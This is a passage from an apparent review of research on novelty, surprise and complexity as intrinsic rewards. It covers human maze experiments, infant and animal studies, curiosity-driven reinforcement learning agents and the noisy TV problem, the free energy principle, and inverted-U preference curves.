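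More recently, *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* argued that brief changes in dopamine activity can encode novelty in a way that helps the brain track how uncertain its estimates are. In the recordings it analysed, activity between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after a cue still closely followed the reward prediction error. *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli*, published in 2025, found that new stimuli increased dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. They also changed the dopamine response to familiar cues that predicted something unpleasant, sometimes reversing it. An increase in dopamine therefore doesn't by itself show that an animal finds a new thing rewarding.

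Other brain systems besides dopamine are also involved. *Stimulus Novelty Energizes Actions in the Absence of Explicit Reward* describes a loop in which the hippocampus, a region important for memory, detects new stimuli and activates the dopamine neurons through several other areas. *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking* (Ogasawara et al., 2022) identified a route in monkeys from the temporal cortex to the zona incerta, a small region deep in the brain. The review *Seeking motivation and reward* describes another circuit that runs from the prefrontal cortex through the zona incerta to the midbrain. Activating this circuit's pathways increased intense investigation and suppressing them reduced it, but low-level investigation did not change.

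### A maze that rewards novelty seekers

Two experiments at one laboratory in Lausanne compared novelty with alternative explanations of people's choices. *Novelty is not surprise* analysed the choices of 12 people who searched for a goal picture by clicking on one of four grey disks under each picture they came to. Of the ten other pictures, seven formed a path to the goal and three were traps. At each trap, three of the disks led to a trap and the fourth led back to the start of the path.

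Random clicking would take about 10,000 actions to find the goal. Participants took 118 on average the first time, with no sign of progress along the way, and fewer than 20 in the next four searches. After the fifth success, the experimenters secretly swapped two of the pictures, and the next search took 68 actions on average.

The experimenters compared 13 models, including one that chose at random. Before people first found the goal, models rewarded for novelty predicted their choices best. The full model predicted 51 per cent of these choices, against 25 per cent by chance. The best model rewarded for surprise predicted 46 per cent. Models that start with a high reward estimate for every action predicted 36 per cent at most. These models favour actions that the person has seldom tried, while a model rewarded for novelty will also take a familiar action if it leads to a rare picture several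 steps later.

The experimenters tested whether people had only learned to avoid the traps, using two models that treated the most frequent pictures as bad and ignored finer differences in novelty. Both did much worse than the full model. Surprise was useful after the swap. To match how people adapted, the model had to learn more than eight times faster from very unexpected results than from expected ones. In recordings of brain activity from ten of the participants, signals related to novelty began about 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and those related to surprise came at around 300.

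The participants had seen all the pictures before they began, so novelty in this experiment meant how rarely they had come across a picture in the maze. People looking for the goal had good reason to seek out rare pictures, because they kept falling into the traps and the pictures nearest the goal were the ones they visited least. The experimenters predicted that people who expected a second, better goal would spend a lot of time in a part of the maze full of novel pictures, even if it led nowhere.

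### Fifty pictures that lead nowhere

Modirshanechi and colleagues tested this prediction in a larger maze of 61 pictures. Six pictures formed a path to the goals, and two were traps. At the fourth picture on the path, one disk led to one of 50 other pictures at random, none of which was a goal. In each of these 50, one disk, always in the same position, led back to the path, and the other two led to another of the 50 at random.

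The participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not that each of them would almost certainly reach the same one every time. That goal was worth 2 francs for 21 of the 57 people in the analysis, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17. People who kept reaching the 2-franc goal had good reason to look for a better one, while those who had found the 4-franc goal had no financial reason to look further.

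People searched longer before returning to their goal when it was worth less, and they spent a larger share of that time among the random pictures. The 2-franc group did not search noticeably less from one round to the next. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring the random pictures, though less.

The participants didn't wander simply because they were lost. When the experimenters later asked for a map, at least 75 per cent of them correctly drew each link from the traps to the last picture before the goals, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole way. The 4-franc group also couldn't have been hoping for more money. Modirshanechi and colleagues explain the wandering by an intrinsic reward for novelty that people weigh against the money. Each of the 50 pictures comes up rarely, so they all stay fairly novel. The researchers compare this to endless scrolling on social media. Their explanation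 is incomplete because they fitted the model's weights for novelty and money separately to each group, so the model describes how much the 4-franc group still cared about novelty but doesn't explain why.

The random pictures distinguish the candidate rewards much as the fair coin did. An agent rewarded for information gain eventually stops seeking them out, while one rewarded for surprise keeps getting log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, for every random move. An agent rewarded for novelty also keeps returning, but because the pictures are rare, not because the outcomes of its moves are unpredictable.

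The novelty model clearly outperformed the others on participants left out of the fitting, both overall and in each of the three groups. Information gain came second overall. The researchers tested their method on simulated agents, and it correctly identified the model that had produced the data. They also ran the fitted models through the maze and compared 43 statistics of the models' behaviour with those of the participants. Novelty came closest, but surprise and information gain roughly reproduced several of the main patterns. The novelty model predicted just over 40 per cent of individual choices in the first round and more than 60 per cent in the fifth, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.

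The model with novelty has 27 adjustable parameters, so details other than novelty may explain part of its success, although all three intrinsic-reward models were equally flexible. The researchers also excluded four people who, after the first round, took more than three times as many actions as their group's average, because they judged that these people were not paying attention. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group. If they were exploring, the published results understate how much people wander when they have nothing to gain.

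The definition of novelty may matter as well, although Modirshanechi and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for any measure of how infrequent a state is. Their measure is based on relative frequency, so an agent that moved only among the 50 random pictures would find each of them about equally novel indefinitely. A bonus of 1/√N would shrink with each visit until the 4 francs outweighed it. Five rounds may be too few to distinguish the two measures.

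The result applies most directly to people searching for a goal who can choose what to see next. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare their random pictures to switching channels rather than watching static on one channel. They leave open whether novelty also drives people who are only watching or have no goal. In some other tasks, people seem to follow their own learning progress rather than novelty.

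## Surprise as a reward

In the Lausanne maze, agents rewarded for surprise predicted people's choices less well than agents rewarded for novelty. The agents rewarded for surprise measured it by how improbable an observation was. A result can also surprise people because it is far from what they predicted, or because it changes their beliefs.

Modirshanechi and colleagues' taxonomy groups definitions of surprise by what is needed to calculate them. Improbability requires only the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. The size of a prediction error requires the predictor's best guess and a way to measure how far off it was. A change of belief requires everything the observer believed about the hidden state of the world, such as which coin someone is tossing, before and after the observation.

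Suppose a coin is fair but lands on its edge once in a thousand tosses. A program records heads as 1, tails as 0 and the edge as 0.5, and it always predicts the average, 0.5. When the coin lands heads or tails, the program's squared error is 0.25. When the coin lands on its edge, the error is zero, even though this is the rarest result and carries about 10 bits of surprise. None of the three results changes any belief about the coin, because its odds are already known.

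The size of the error depends on how the program encodes the results. Suppose it instead uses three numbers, one for each result, and sets the number for the actual result to 1 and the others to 0. The absolute errors add up to 2(1 − p), where p is the probability of the actual result. That is about 1 for heads and almost 2 for the edge. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that with this encoding the absolute error always ranks events in the same order as improbability, so no experiment could distinguish the two measures. When engineers reward an agent for prediction errors, their choice of encoding therefore determines which errors are large.

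Another kind of surprise in the taxonomy is for detecting that the world has changed. It is an observation's probability under the observer's initial beliefs divided by its probability under their current beliefs. With the coin that is either fair or two-headed, the observer gives tails a probability of 1 in 4 before the first toss and 1 in 2,050 after ten heads in a row, so a tail then scores 512.5. Landing on edge scores 1, because it is equally rare with either coin. If there was a 1 per cent chance that someone had just swapped the coin for a fresh one, a tail raises that chance to 84 per cent, while an edge landing leaves it at 1 per cent. An observer can use this kind of surprise to decide when to give up old beliefs, which may be why people in the earlier of the two mazes seemed to learn faster from very unexpected results.

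### Infants and impossible events

Infants look longer at events that adults find impossible. At two and a half months, for example, they look longer when a ball seems to have rolled through a solid wall than when the wall has stopped it. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* treats as an open question whether looking longer shows only that infants have detected something surprising or also that they are motivated to explore it.

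In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) showed 110 infants aged 11 months either an event that violated expectations about objects or a nearly identical one that did not. Infants learned more effectively about an object that had violated expectations, and explored it more. Their actions also matched what they had seen, as they tended to bang an object that had passed through a wall and drop one that had floated in mid-air.

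Perez and Feigenson (2021), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, repeated the experiment with a toy truck and a ball. They rolled one toy down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall whose top the infant could see. When they lifted the screen, 22 infants saw the toy in front of the wall and 24 saw it on the far side, an impossible result. The experimenter then turned the wall round to show its face and gave the infant both toys for 30 seconds. Infants who had seen the impossible result spent more time than the others looking at the toy that had rolled while touching it.

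In a second experiment, turning the wall round revealed a large hole. Infants who saw the hole no longer explored the toy more. A third experiment gave the same result, and the longer infants looked at the hole, the more they ignored the toy afterwards. These results are also evidence against the idea that surprise merely excites infants, because those who saw the hole had first seen the same impossible event.

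Perez and Feigenson work in the Lab for Child Development, which produced the original finding, so their replication is not independent. Other teams have found similar effects with different methods. Perez and Feigenson describe an experiment by Sim and Xu, who showed 13-month-olds two boxes of balls of many colours and drew a handful from each, apparently at random. The infants spent more time touching and reaching into the box that had yielded balls of a single colour. That result was improbable but physically possible, so events need not be impossible to prompt exploration. The lab's publication list, *Surprise-Induced Learning*, includes a 2025 paper that reports better learning after violations of social expectations.

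In *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events*, Völter, Tomašić and colleagues (2023) in Vienna tried the same approach with dogs. They moved a ball behind two screens with a gap between them. Some dogs saw the ball cross the gap. Others saw an impossible version, in which it went behind the first screen and came out from behind the second without appearing in the gap. The 63 dogs in the analysis then had three minutes with the ball and two other toys. Dogs that had seen the impossible version spent an average of 43.9 seconds with the ball, compared with 16.4 seconds for the rest. The evidence is weaker than this difference suggests. The two groups differed significantly in the share of the three minutes they spent with the ball (p = 0.040), but the difference in its share of their time with any toy just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.057). Dogs that had seen the impossible version were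 also no more likely to go to the ball first.

Pupil measurements are mixed too. The dogs' pupils widened more at impossible events in two earlier experiments by the Vienna team. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* measured the pupils of infants aged 9 to 10 months and did not find a clear response to violations of expectation across different kinds of knowledge, though it tested only 21 infants.

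None of these experiments shows that surprise is a reinforcer, because the experimenter produced the surprising event and the infants and dogs did not have to do anything to get it. Any reward for surprise would have come when the screen went up, before anyone handed over a toy, and the toy behaved normally afterward. Infants who bang a truck that has passed through a wall may be trying to repeat the event, as one would expect if it had been rewarding, or they may be testing whether the truck is solid.

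The experiments with the hole suggest that infants explore to learn. Seeing the hole doesn't change how improbable the event was, but it leaves infants less to find out. Still, infants who wanted more surprises might also lose interest, since an ordinary truck and a wall with a hole are unlikely to surprise them again. An experimenter could separate these explanations by letting infants trigger an event that stays unpredictable however often they see it. Infants who find surprise itself rewarding should keep triggering it.

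Völter and colleagues use Berlyne's distinction between diversive exploration, which seeks stimulation, and specific exploration, which seeks a particular piece of information. Pressing a lever for light looks like diversive exploration, while handling a toy that has just seemed to pass through a wall looks like specific exploration. Surprise could prompt specific exploration by showing an infant where its knowledge is wrong, even if the surprise itself is not rewarding.

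### Paying for prediction errors

A programmer can make surprise a reward for an artificial agent. Jürgen Schmidhuber did this in 1991, in *A Possibility for Implementing Curiosity and Boredom in Model-Building Neural Controllers*. He used one neural network to choose actions and another to predict their results, and gave the first network more reward when the second made larger errors.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues developed the best-known modern version in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). At each step, the program does the following:

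1. It encodes the current image as a short list of numbers.
2. The agent chooses an action.
3. The predictor uses the encoding and the action to predict the encoding of the next image.
4. The program encodes the image that actually arrives, and rewards the agent in proportion to the squared difference between the two lists.
5. The predictor trains on what happened, so that its error should be smaller next time, while the policy trains to collect more reward.

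If the predictor predicts (3, 1) and the next image is encoded as (3, 3), the squared difference is 0² + 2² = 4. As the agent repeats the action, the predictor learns to predict (3, 3) and the reward falls towards zero. To keep getting rewarded, the agent has to find something the predictor cannot yet predict.

The first step, encoding each image as a list of numbers, matters most. Without an encoder, the agent would have to predict every pixel, and it would get a lot of reward from watching leaves move in the wind because their motion is hard to predict. An encoder trained only to make prediction easier could turn every image into the same numbers. Those would be easy to predict, so the reward would vanish everywhere.

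Pathak and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to infer the agent's actions, as E3B does. The leaves look the same whether the agent turns left or right, so representing them doesn't help the encoder infer the action. In one test, the team replaced 40 per cent of the agent's view in a three-dimensional game with random noise. The agent still learned to reach its goal, but a version that predicted pixels did much worse than it had without the noise.

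This encoder can also lose information that matters. Pathak and colleagues wanted it to keep things like a vehicle driven by someone else, which could run the agent over. But training an encoder to infer the agent's actions doesn't guarantee this, because the vehicle may be no help in inferring which action the agent took.

### The noisy TV

Even a perfect predictor makes errors if the world is random. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), prove that for an ideal Bayesian predictor

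expected surprise = expected information gain + irreducible noise.

Before the first toss of a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, the expected surprise is 0.811 bits, of which 0.311 bits are information about which coin it is and 0.5 bits are noise. Once a tail comes up, the coin must be fair, and all the remaining surprise is noise. The predictor can't improve any further, so more training won't lower the expected reward of 1 bit per toss.

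If a hundred tosses of the fair coin include at least one tail, their total surprise is exactly 101 bits, but the information gain, measured by comparing the observer's final beliefs with its initial ones, is only 1 bit. A hundred tosses of the two-headed coin also give the observer almost 1 bit of information, but their total surprise is slightly less than 1 bit and stays below 1 bit however long the tossing continues. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore receives about a hundred times as much reward from the fair coin, even though it learns about the same amount from either.

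Most reinforcement learning agents give later rewards less weight, but this does not remove the problem. If the weight falls by 1 per cent at each step, an endless series of fair coin tosses, at one bit each, is worth 100 bits. A room that offers 50 bits of surprise on the first visit and none afterwards is worth at most 50, so an agent choosing between them will stay with the coin. A television that shows a new random picture at every step is worth far more than a coin, and the tendency of agents to get stuck on such sources is called the noisy TV problem.

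Rewarding surprise can work well because, in a world without randomness, the formula's noise term is zero and expected surprise equals expected information gain. For real predictors, which are not ideal, the two match only roughly. Elmoznino and colleagues note that surprise does very well as a reward in worlds without randomness and fails in random ones.

Viteri and colleagues apply a reward for surprise to their machine with an alarm, where an agent must give up the random display to learn about the alarm. The first observation carries 2 bits of entropy whichever the agent chooses. After that, the display provides another bit every second step, while an agent that chose to learn about the alarm sees a dark screen. They prove that every policy that maximises surprise keeps the display, regardless of how much weight it gives to later rewards.

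In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on dozens of games with prediction error as the only reward. They did not see randomness distract the agents in those games, so they tested for it in a three-dimensional maze with a reward at the end. They put a television on a wall and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. Agents learned to reach the end far more slowly with the television than without it, although some did so consistently with enough training.

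Engineers have since designed rewards that ignore much of the noise, so this experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a test of what agents can do. It still shows that a random source can hold back learning even when the agent also has a goal to reach. Hou, An and Du, in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), still described exploration with such noise as an open problem. They say many methods eventually learn to ignore the noise, but only after wasting a lot of experience.

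### When the agent holds the remote control

One encoder in the maze experiment, like Pathak's, was trained to infer the agent's actions, but it did not protect the agent from the television. Hou and colleagues distinguish a television that is already on from one the agent controls with a remote. An encoder trained to infer actions can filter out the first, because the picture reveals nothing about what the agent did. When the agent has a remote, the picture helps the encoder infer actions, because a change of picture is good evidence that the agent has just pressed the button.

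The encoder cannot leave out randomness that the agent itself causes. Suppose a fair coin moves only when the agent presses a button that tosses it. If the coin changes from heads to tails, the agent must have pressed the button. To infer that action from two separately encoded images, the encoder has to represent which side is up in each. The predictor cannot know how the next toss will land, so the agent keeps earning a reward for pressing the button. If someone else tossed the coin, the side facing up would not help identify the agent's action, and the encoder could leave it out.

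The encoder is useful because it separates what the agent affects from what it does not, but an outcome the agent affects can still be random and impossible to learn. An agent can control when a coin is tossed but not how it lands. Similarly, people in the Lausanne maze reached each new random picture by clicking, but could not control which picture appeared.

### An animal in a dark room

Under Karl Friston's free energy principle, by contrast, organisms act to minimise surprise. To stay alive, an animal must keep its temperature, blood chemistry and many other variables within narrow limits, and a fish that is repeatedly stranded on land will soon die. Friston argues that an organism that minimises surprise over time will stay in the small set of states in which it can survive.

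The theory uses free energy because calculating surprise exactly is often too hard. Modirshanechi and colleagues write free energy as surprise plus the divergence of the observer's approximate beliefs from the correct ones. The divergence is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. If the first toss of our coin lands heads, the surprise is 0.415 bits. An observer who still gives the fair and two-headed coins a probability of 1/2 each has a free energy of 0.5 bits. Changing these probabilities to the correct 1/3 for fair and 2/3 for two-headed lowers the free energy to 0.415 bits. No further change of belief can lower it, so the observer can do better next time only by acting, for example by moving to a place where observations are easier to predict.

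The theory that animals minimise surprise seems to predict that they will find a dark, silent room and stay there, because little in it would surprise them. But animals don't do this, and rats will even work for light. This is the dark-room problem, and it resembles the objection to Berlyne's curiosity drive.

Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on what an organism expects, and that evolution and experience have given most animals expectations that a dark room violates. If an animal's model of the world gives a probability of 0.9 to being somewhere light, then light carries 0.15 bits of surprise and darkness 3.3 bits, so the animal should leave the dark room. For an animal adapted to caves, the numbers could be reversed. A hungry animal in a dark room would also face growing surprise, because it expects to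 be fed most of the time.

This answers the objection as stated, because minimising surprise doesn't imply a preference for dark rooms. But the principle alone doesn't predict what an animal will do in one. If the animal leaves, we can say that it expected light, and if it stays, that it expected darkness. Almost any behaviour minimises surprise under some set of expectations. The word "expect" also changes meaning here. An animal that has spent a week in the dark has every reason to predict more darkness, so if it still tries to get out, its supposed expectation of light is hard to distinguish from a preference for light.

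Researchers can still test a particular model if they fix the animal's expectations before looking at its behaviour, for instance by deriving them from how it was raised. If animals learn to expect what they grew up with, those from bare cages should work less for flashing lights. Dickson and Mittleman found that the effect of such cages varied with the strain and sex of their mice, so this simple version predicts behaviour poorly. A fixed expectation of light also would not explain why rats tire of a light and start working for it again when it moves. Researchers could instead assume that rats expect regular change, but the explanation would then rest on a preference for change.

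Later versions of the theory rely less on such expectations to explain exploration. In these versions, an agent chooses actions that minimize expected free energy, which is lower for actions expected to bring more information. Such an agent might look around a dark room for the switch, partly because its objective now rewards information gain.

### Agents that avoid surprise

In *SMiRL* (first released in 2019), Berseth, Geng and colleagues showed that minimising surprise can produce useful behaviour in an artificial agent. Their program estimates how probable each state is from what the agent has encountered so far in the current attempt. It rewards the agent with the logarithm of the current state's estimated probability, so familiar states earn more.

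In *Tetris*, where falling blocks fill up a board, the program estimates how often each cell has been full. If a cell has been full in one step out of a hundred, the agent receives a penalty of 6.6 bits for finding it full again and almost no penalty for finding it empty. If the agent does nothing, blocks pile up in cells that have nearly always been empty. To keep the board looking familiar, it has to clear rows, which is also how a player survives. The agents learned to do this without receiving any points. Others learned to dodge fireballs in a shooting game and to keep a simulated human body from falling over.

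In these worlds, blocks keep falling and fireballs keep coming, so the agent has to act to keep things as they are. There is no dark room where it could avoid surprise by doing nothing. In a quiet maze, the same reward would give the agent little reason to leave the starting square. The results support the idea that an organism can maintain itself by avoiding surprise in an unstable world, but they do not explain why well-fed rats in a quiet chamber press for light.

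Since neither seeking nor avoiding surprise works everywhere, other teams have combined the two. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021), Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues had two policies take turns controlling the same agent. One is trained to bring about surprising observations, and the other to make them predictable again. This pushes the first policy toward situations that the second has not yet learned to control.

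In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues let a single agent choose between seeking surprise and avoiding it. The agent tries each aim and measures how far the entropy of the states it meets differs from what random behaviour would produce. It then favours the aim that makes the larger difference, which is usually seeking surprise in a calm world and avoiding it in a chaotic one. This measures the agent's influence over entropy, but does not distinguish randomness from something the agent could learn. In an otherwise calm room, an agent with a remote control for a noisy television could still end up changing channels, because doing so has a large effect on entropy.

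## Complexity as a reward

An agent that seeks surprise can get stuck in front of a noisy television, while one that avoids surprise may never leave the first square of a quiet maze. Many psychologists have thought that animals instead seek a moderate amount of complexity. Whether they are right depends partly on how complexity is defined, because researchers use several measures that can rank the same two images in opposite orders.

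### Four ways to measure complexity

The simplest measure of complexity is the number of parts. Saayman (1963) called objects with more components more complex, and Dickson and Mittleman ranked their lights and levers in much the same way. For an image, one can count edges instead. *Edge structure influences infants’ and toddlers’ engagement with natural scenes* cites evidence that images with denser edges look more complex to adults.

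Three example images are each a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. The first is blank, the second is a fine black-and-white chessboard, and the third is random, with a coin toss deciding whether each cell is black or white. The chessboard has the most edges, because every cell differs from its neighbours. In the random image, only about half of the neighbouring pairs differ.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the cells are, which depends on what information the predictor uses. If it uses only the fact that half the cells are black, each cell has 1 bit of uncertainty in both the chessboard and the random dots. If it also uses the colour of a neighbouring cell, only the first cell of the chessboard is uncertain, while the random dots are as unpredictable as before.

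A third measure is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the image, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A line or two of code can draw the chessboard, but the shortest program for the random dots is almost certainly about as long as a list of all the cells. No method can find the shortest program for every image, so researchers estimate its length by compressing the image file. Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016), in *Liking versus Complexity*, did this for patterns of circles, hexagons, squares and triangles, and found a correlation of 0.95 between compressed file size and how complex people thought the patterns were.

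| Measure | Blank | Chessboard | Random dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges between cells | 0 | about 2 million | about 1 million |
| Entropy, each cell on its own | 0 | 1 million bits | 1 million bits |
| Entropy, using a neighbouring cell | 0 | 1 bit | 1 million bits |
| Shortest description | very short | very short | about 1 million bits |
| Structure to extract | almost none | a little | almost none |

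The random dots have the highest entropy and the longest description, but people soon tire of them, as they do of television snow. The fourth measure therefore counts only the structure that an observer can extract. One way to do this is to split the description of an image into a rule and the details that the rule leaves open, and count only the length of the rule. For the random dots the rule is short ("toss a coin for each cell"), and the million bits are all detail. By this measure all three images are simple, and a photograph of a busy street is more complex than any of them. The amount of structure also depends on the observer. A page of Greek has much more of it for someone who reads Greek than for someone who doesn't know the alphabet.

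### The inverted U

Sheldon (1969) noted that laboratory animals usually approached new things, while field studies more often reported avoidance. Several theorists tried to reconcile these findings by proposing that an animal has an optimum level of novelty or complexity. It would approach things near that level and avoid things far above it. A graph of preference against complexity would then look like an upside-down U.

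Berlyne based his version on arousal, which is roughly how alert and excited an animal is. He held that every stimulus has some power to arouse, known as its arousal potential. According to *Examining Complexity across Domains*, this potential depends mainly on properties such as complexity, but also on physical qualities such as brightness and on what the stimulus means to the animal. Berlyne thought that conflict between incompatible responses also raises arousal. His graph, called the Wundt curve after the nineteenth-century psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, shows pleasure rising with arousal potential to a peak and then falling until the stimulus is unpleasant.

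In 1957, William Dember and Robert Earl proposed that each animal has its own level of complexity and prefers stimuli slightly above it. They called such a stimulus a pacer, because time spent with it raises the animal's level. The animal then prefers more complex stimuli.

The two theories differ on how experience changes preference. Berlyne expected repetition to make a stimulus less arousing. According to *Harmonic Structure Predicts the Enjoyment of Uplifting Trance Music*, he thought that people would find something new and complex unpleasant at first, then pleasant, and finally neither. Something simple should just become boring. In his theory, the preferred level of stimulation can also rise or fall, because highly aroused people seek certainty and under-aroused people seek stimulation. In Dember and Earl's theory, experience only raises the preferred level. If complexity meant entropy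 or description length, their theory would imply that animals eventually prefer random dots, so it is plausible only if complexity means structure that the animal can extract.

Heyduk (1975), in *Rated preference for musical compositions as it relates to complexity*, tested how repetition affects liking, using four piano pieces whose chords and rhythms differed in complexity. Liking had a single peak across the four pieces, and changes in liking over 16 more hearings of one piece were consistent with an optimal level of complexity. Hargreaves (1984) explains that repetition should change liking because music becomes less complex to listeners as they get to know it.

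Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, found no such optimum. They played people 40 unfamiliar instrumental excerpts, 28 times each over about four weeks. Musicians had sorted the excerpts into four levels of complexity. Listeners came to like the music more at every level, including the simplest. According to Madison and Schiölde, liking fell in earlier studies mainly when the music was synthetic, had a single melodic line or was repeated within one session. Simple music may therefore become dull within an hour but keep its appeal over a month, much as rats tire of a light and work for it again the next day.

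The evidence for Dember and Earl's theory is suggestive. The infant study of natural scenes cites earlier findings that the most complex pattern infants prefer becomes more complex with age. The theory predicts this, but younger infants also see fine detail less well, which could explain the same findings. Denny (1975), in *The rat's long-term preference for complexity in its environment*, raises a problem for Berlyne. Rats that lived alone preferred the more complex compartments of a cage, but spent much of their time there resting. Denny concluded that the complexity had given them shelter and lowered their arousal.

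### When infants and monkeys look away

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, calculated how complex each event should be for an infant, then checked whether the infant looked away from it. They measured complexity as the event's surprise, calculated as for the coin. In the first experiment, 42 infants aged seven or eight months watched a screen on which a cover repeatedly rose to reveal a toy or nothing. After the first reveal, the toy appeared with a probability that was fixed within each sequence but ranged from 0 to 1 across sequences. Each sequence ended when the infant looked away for one second, or after one minute.

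The predictor counted each outcome, starting both counts at one. After four toys in a row, it assigned a probability of 5/6 to another toy, which is 0.26 bits of surprise, and 1/6 to an empty space, which is 2.6 bits. Infants were most likely to look away when an event's surprise was very low or very high, and least likely when it was around 1.25 bits, the surprise of an event with a probability of 42 per cent.

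The U-shaped effect was much larger in the second experiment, in which 30 infants watched three boxes with a toy popping out of one at a time. To test for this effect, Kidd and colleagues standardised the surprise of each event and squared it, so that both unusually low and unusually high surprise gave large numbers. In the first experiment, a rise of one standard deviation in this squared score multiplied the chance of looking away by only 1.05, which barely reached significance (p = 0.049). In the second, it multiplied the chance by 1.31, or by 1.43 if the predictor also took account of the previous toy. The analysis allowed for fatigue and for how long infants typically look, but not for differences between individual infants.

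Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022), in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, showed five male rhesus macaques 80 sequences of coloured shapes popping out of three boxes. The monkeys got a drop of water every 1.5 seconds wherever they looked. Like infants, they looked away most from very predictable and very surprising events, and they were quickest to look at events in between. This U-shaped pattern became much weaker once the analysis controlled for other influences, such as the distance between one shape and the next. Its coefficient for looking away fell from 29.0 to 6.4, and the p-value rose to 0.04. The pattern disappeared when the measure of surprise took account of the preceding shape, although that measure had given the clearest result in infants. Wu and colleagues suspect that this reflects the monkeys' earlier training on tasks in which order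 did not matter.

Two other studies found the same pattern in infants listening to sounds and in young children watching a screen. Celeste Kidd co-authored both of them and the macaque study, so none of these replications is fully independent.

These results are hard to reconcile with the experiments in which infants look longer at impossible events. One possible explanation is that a missing toy is only unlikely, whereas a ball that passes through a wall contradicts something infants believe about objects. Another is that a very surprising event in these sequences can come only after many predictable ones, when an infant may already be bored. Kidd and colleagues controlled for how long an infant had been watching, but not directly for how boring the earlier events had been.

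### Is the curve real?

Researchers can easily find an inverted U after the fact. If liking only rises or only falls with complexity, the stimuli may all have been on one side of the peak. *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings* criticises Berlyne's theory because nobody can predict where the peak will be. It also notes some evidence that the relationship is closer to a straight line when researchers control for familiarity. In *Music predictability and liking enhance pupil dilation and promote motor learning*, an inverted U fitted people's liking for melodies of varying predictability (p = 0.033), but a straight line fitted almost as well (p = 0.041).

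The wider literature is mixed. *Relationship Between Complexity and Liking as a Function of Expertise* lists more than a dozen studies that support the inverted U, while *Examining Complexity across Domains* describes many that found a linear relationship or no clear one. *Berlyne Revisited* notes that even studies that found no inverted U have found that more complex stimuli are more arousing. Berlyne may therefore have been right that complexity increases arousal, but wrong about how arousal relates to pleasure.

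Kidd and colleagues avoided part of the problem by calculating surprise in advance, but they still estimated the optimum of 1.25 bits from the data. A stricter test would be to fix that value before testing a new group of infants, then check whether it predicts when they look away.

An average can also show a peak that no individual has. Suppose 20 people rate a simple, a medium and a complex image 6, 6 and 3, and another ten rate them 3, 6 and 6. The averages are 5, 6 and 4, which peak in the middle, although nobody liked the medium image best. Güçlütürk and colleagues found something like this when 30 people rated 144 patterns. The overall average was an inverted U, but a program that grouped people with similar ratings found 20 who preferred simple patterns and ten who preferred complex ones. There may not be two types of people, because the program had to form at least two groups and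 could have split a continuous range. The average was still a poor guide to what most of them liked. This seems to be less of a problem for the looking studies, since Wu and colleagues report a similar pattern in all five monkeys and cite a later analysis that found it in individual infants.

How much people look at something, however, does not always match how much they like it. In *Amount of stimulus exploration and preference as differential functions of stimulus complexity*, Wohlwill let 28 students view each picture in half-second flashes, as many times as they wanted, and then asked how much they liked it. Judges had rated how much variation each picture contained. The number of flashes rose steadily with complexity, while liking peaked at medium complexity. Fernand Léger's *New York*, the most complex of the paintings, got an average of 8.3 flashes and a rating of 3.9 out of 7. Kandinsky's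 *Two Circles*, of medium complexity, got 6.0 flashes and a rating of 4.5. People may look longer at a complex picture simply because there is more in it to see.

*Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* (Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monkeys would make uncertain events happen rather than just look at them. Japanese macaques used a touchscreen with two buttons and received no food reward. Each button made a puppet pop up from behind a hedge. One always produced it in nearly the same place, while the other scattered it moderately around a spot that moved every five presses. A second experiment paired the moderate button with one that made the puppet appear anywhere at random.

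The macaques chose the moderate button 57 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 60 per cent in the second, compared with 48 and 46 per cent when no puppet appeared. Both increases were statistically significant, but the sample was small, with eight animals in the first analysis and five in the second. The preference was also too weak to detect without the comparison sessions. The difference in speed was clearer. The macaques took about half as long to press the moderate button again as the predictable one, and about a third as long as the random one. This is the best evidence that monkeys will act to bring about moderately unpredictable events.

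### A preference for what can be learned

Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants look away from very predictable events because there is little to learn from them, and from very surprising ones because infants cannot make use of them. On this view, the apparent taste for moderate complexity is a preference for what the observer can learn next. This would explain why people tire of both blank walls and random dots, and it resembles the proposal that observers enjoy getting better at compressing what they see. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* reports that people pay more attention to structured information than to random information, which a preference for entropy alone would not predict.

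The first infant experiment supports this view less than it seems to. With two possible outcomes, the sequences that stay closest to 1.25 bits are those in which the toy appears about half the time. These are close to a series of fair coin tosses, the least predictable sequence the experiment could produce, and only the odds can be learned from them.

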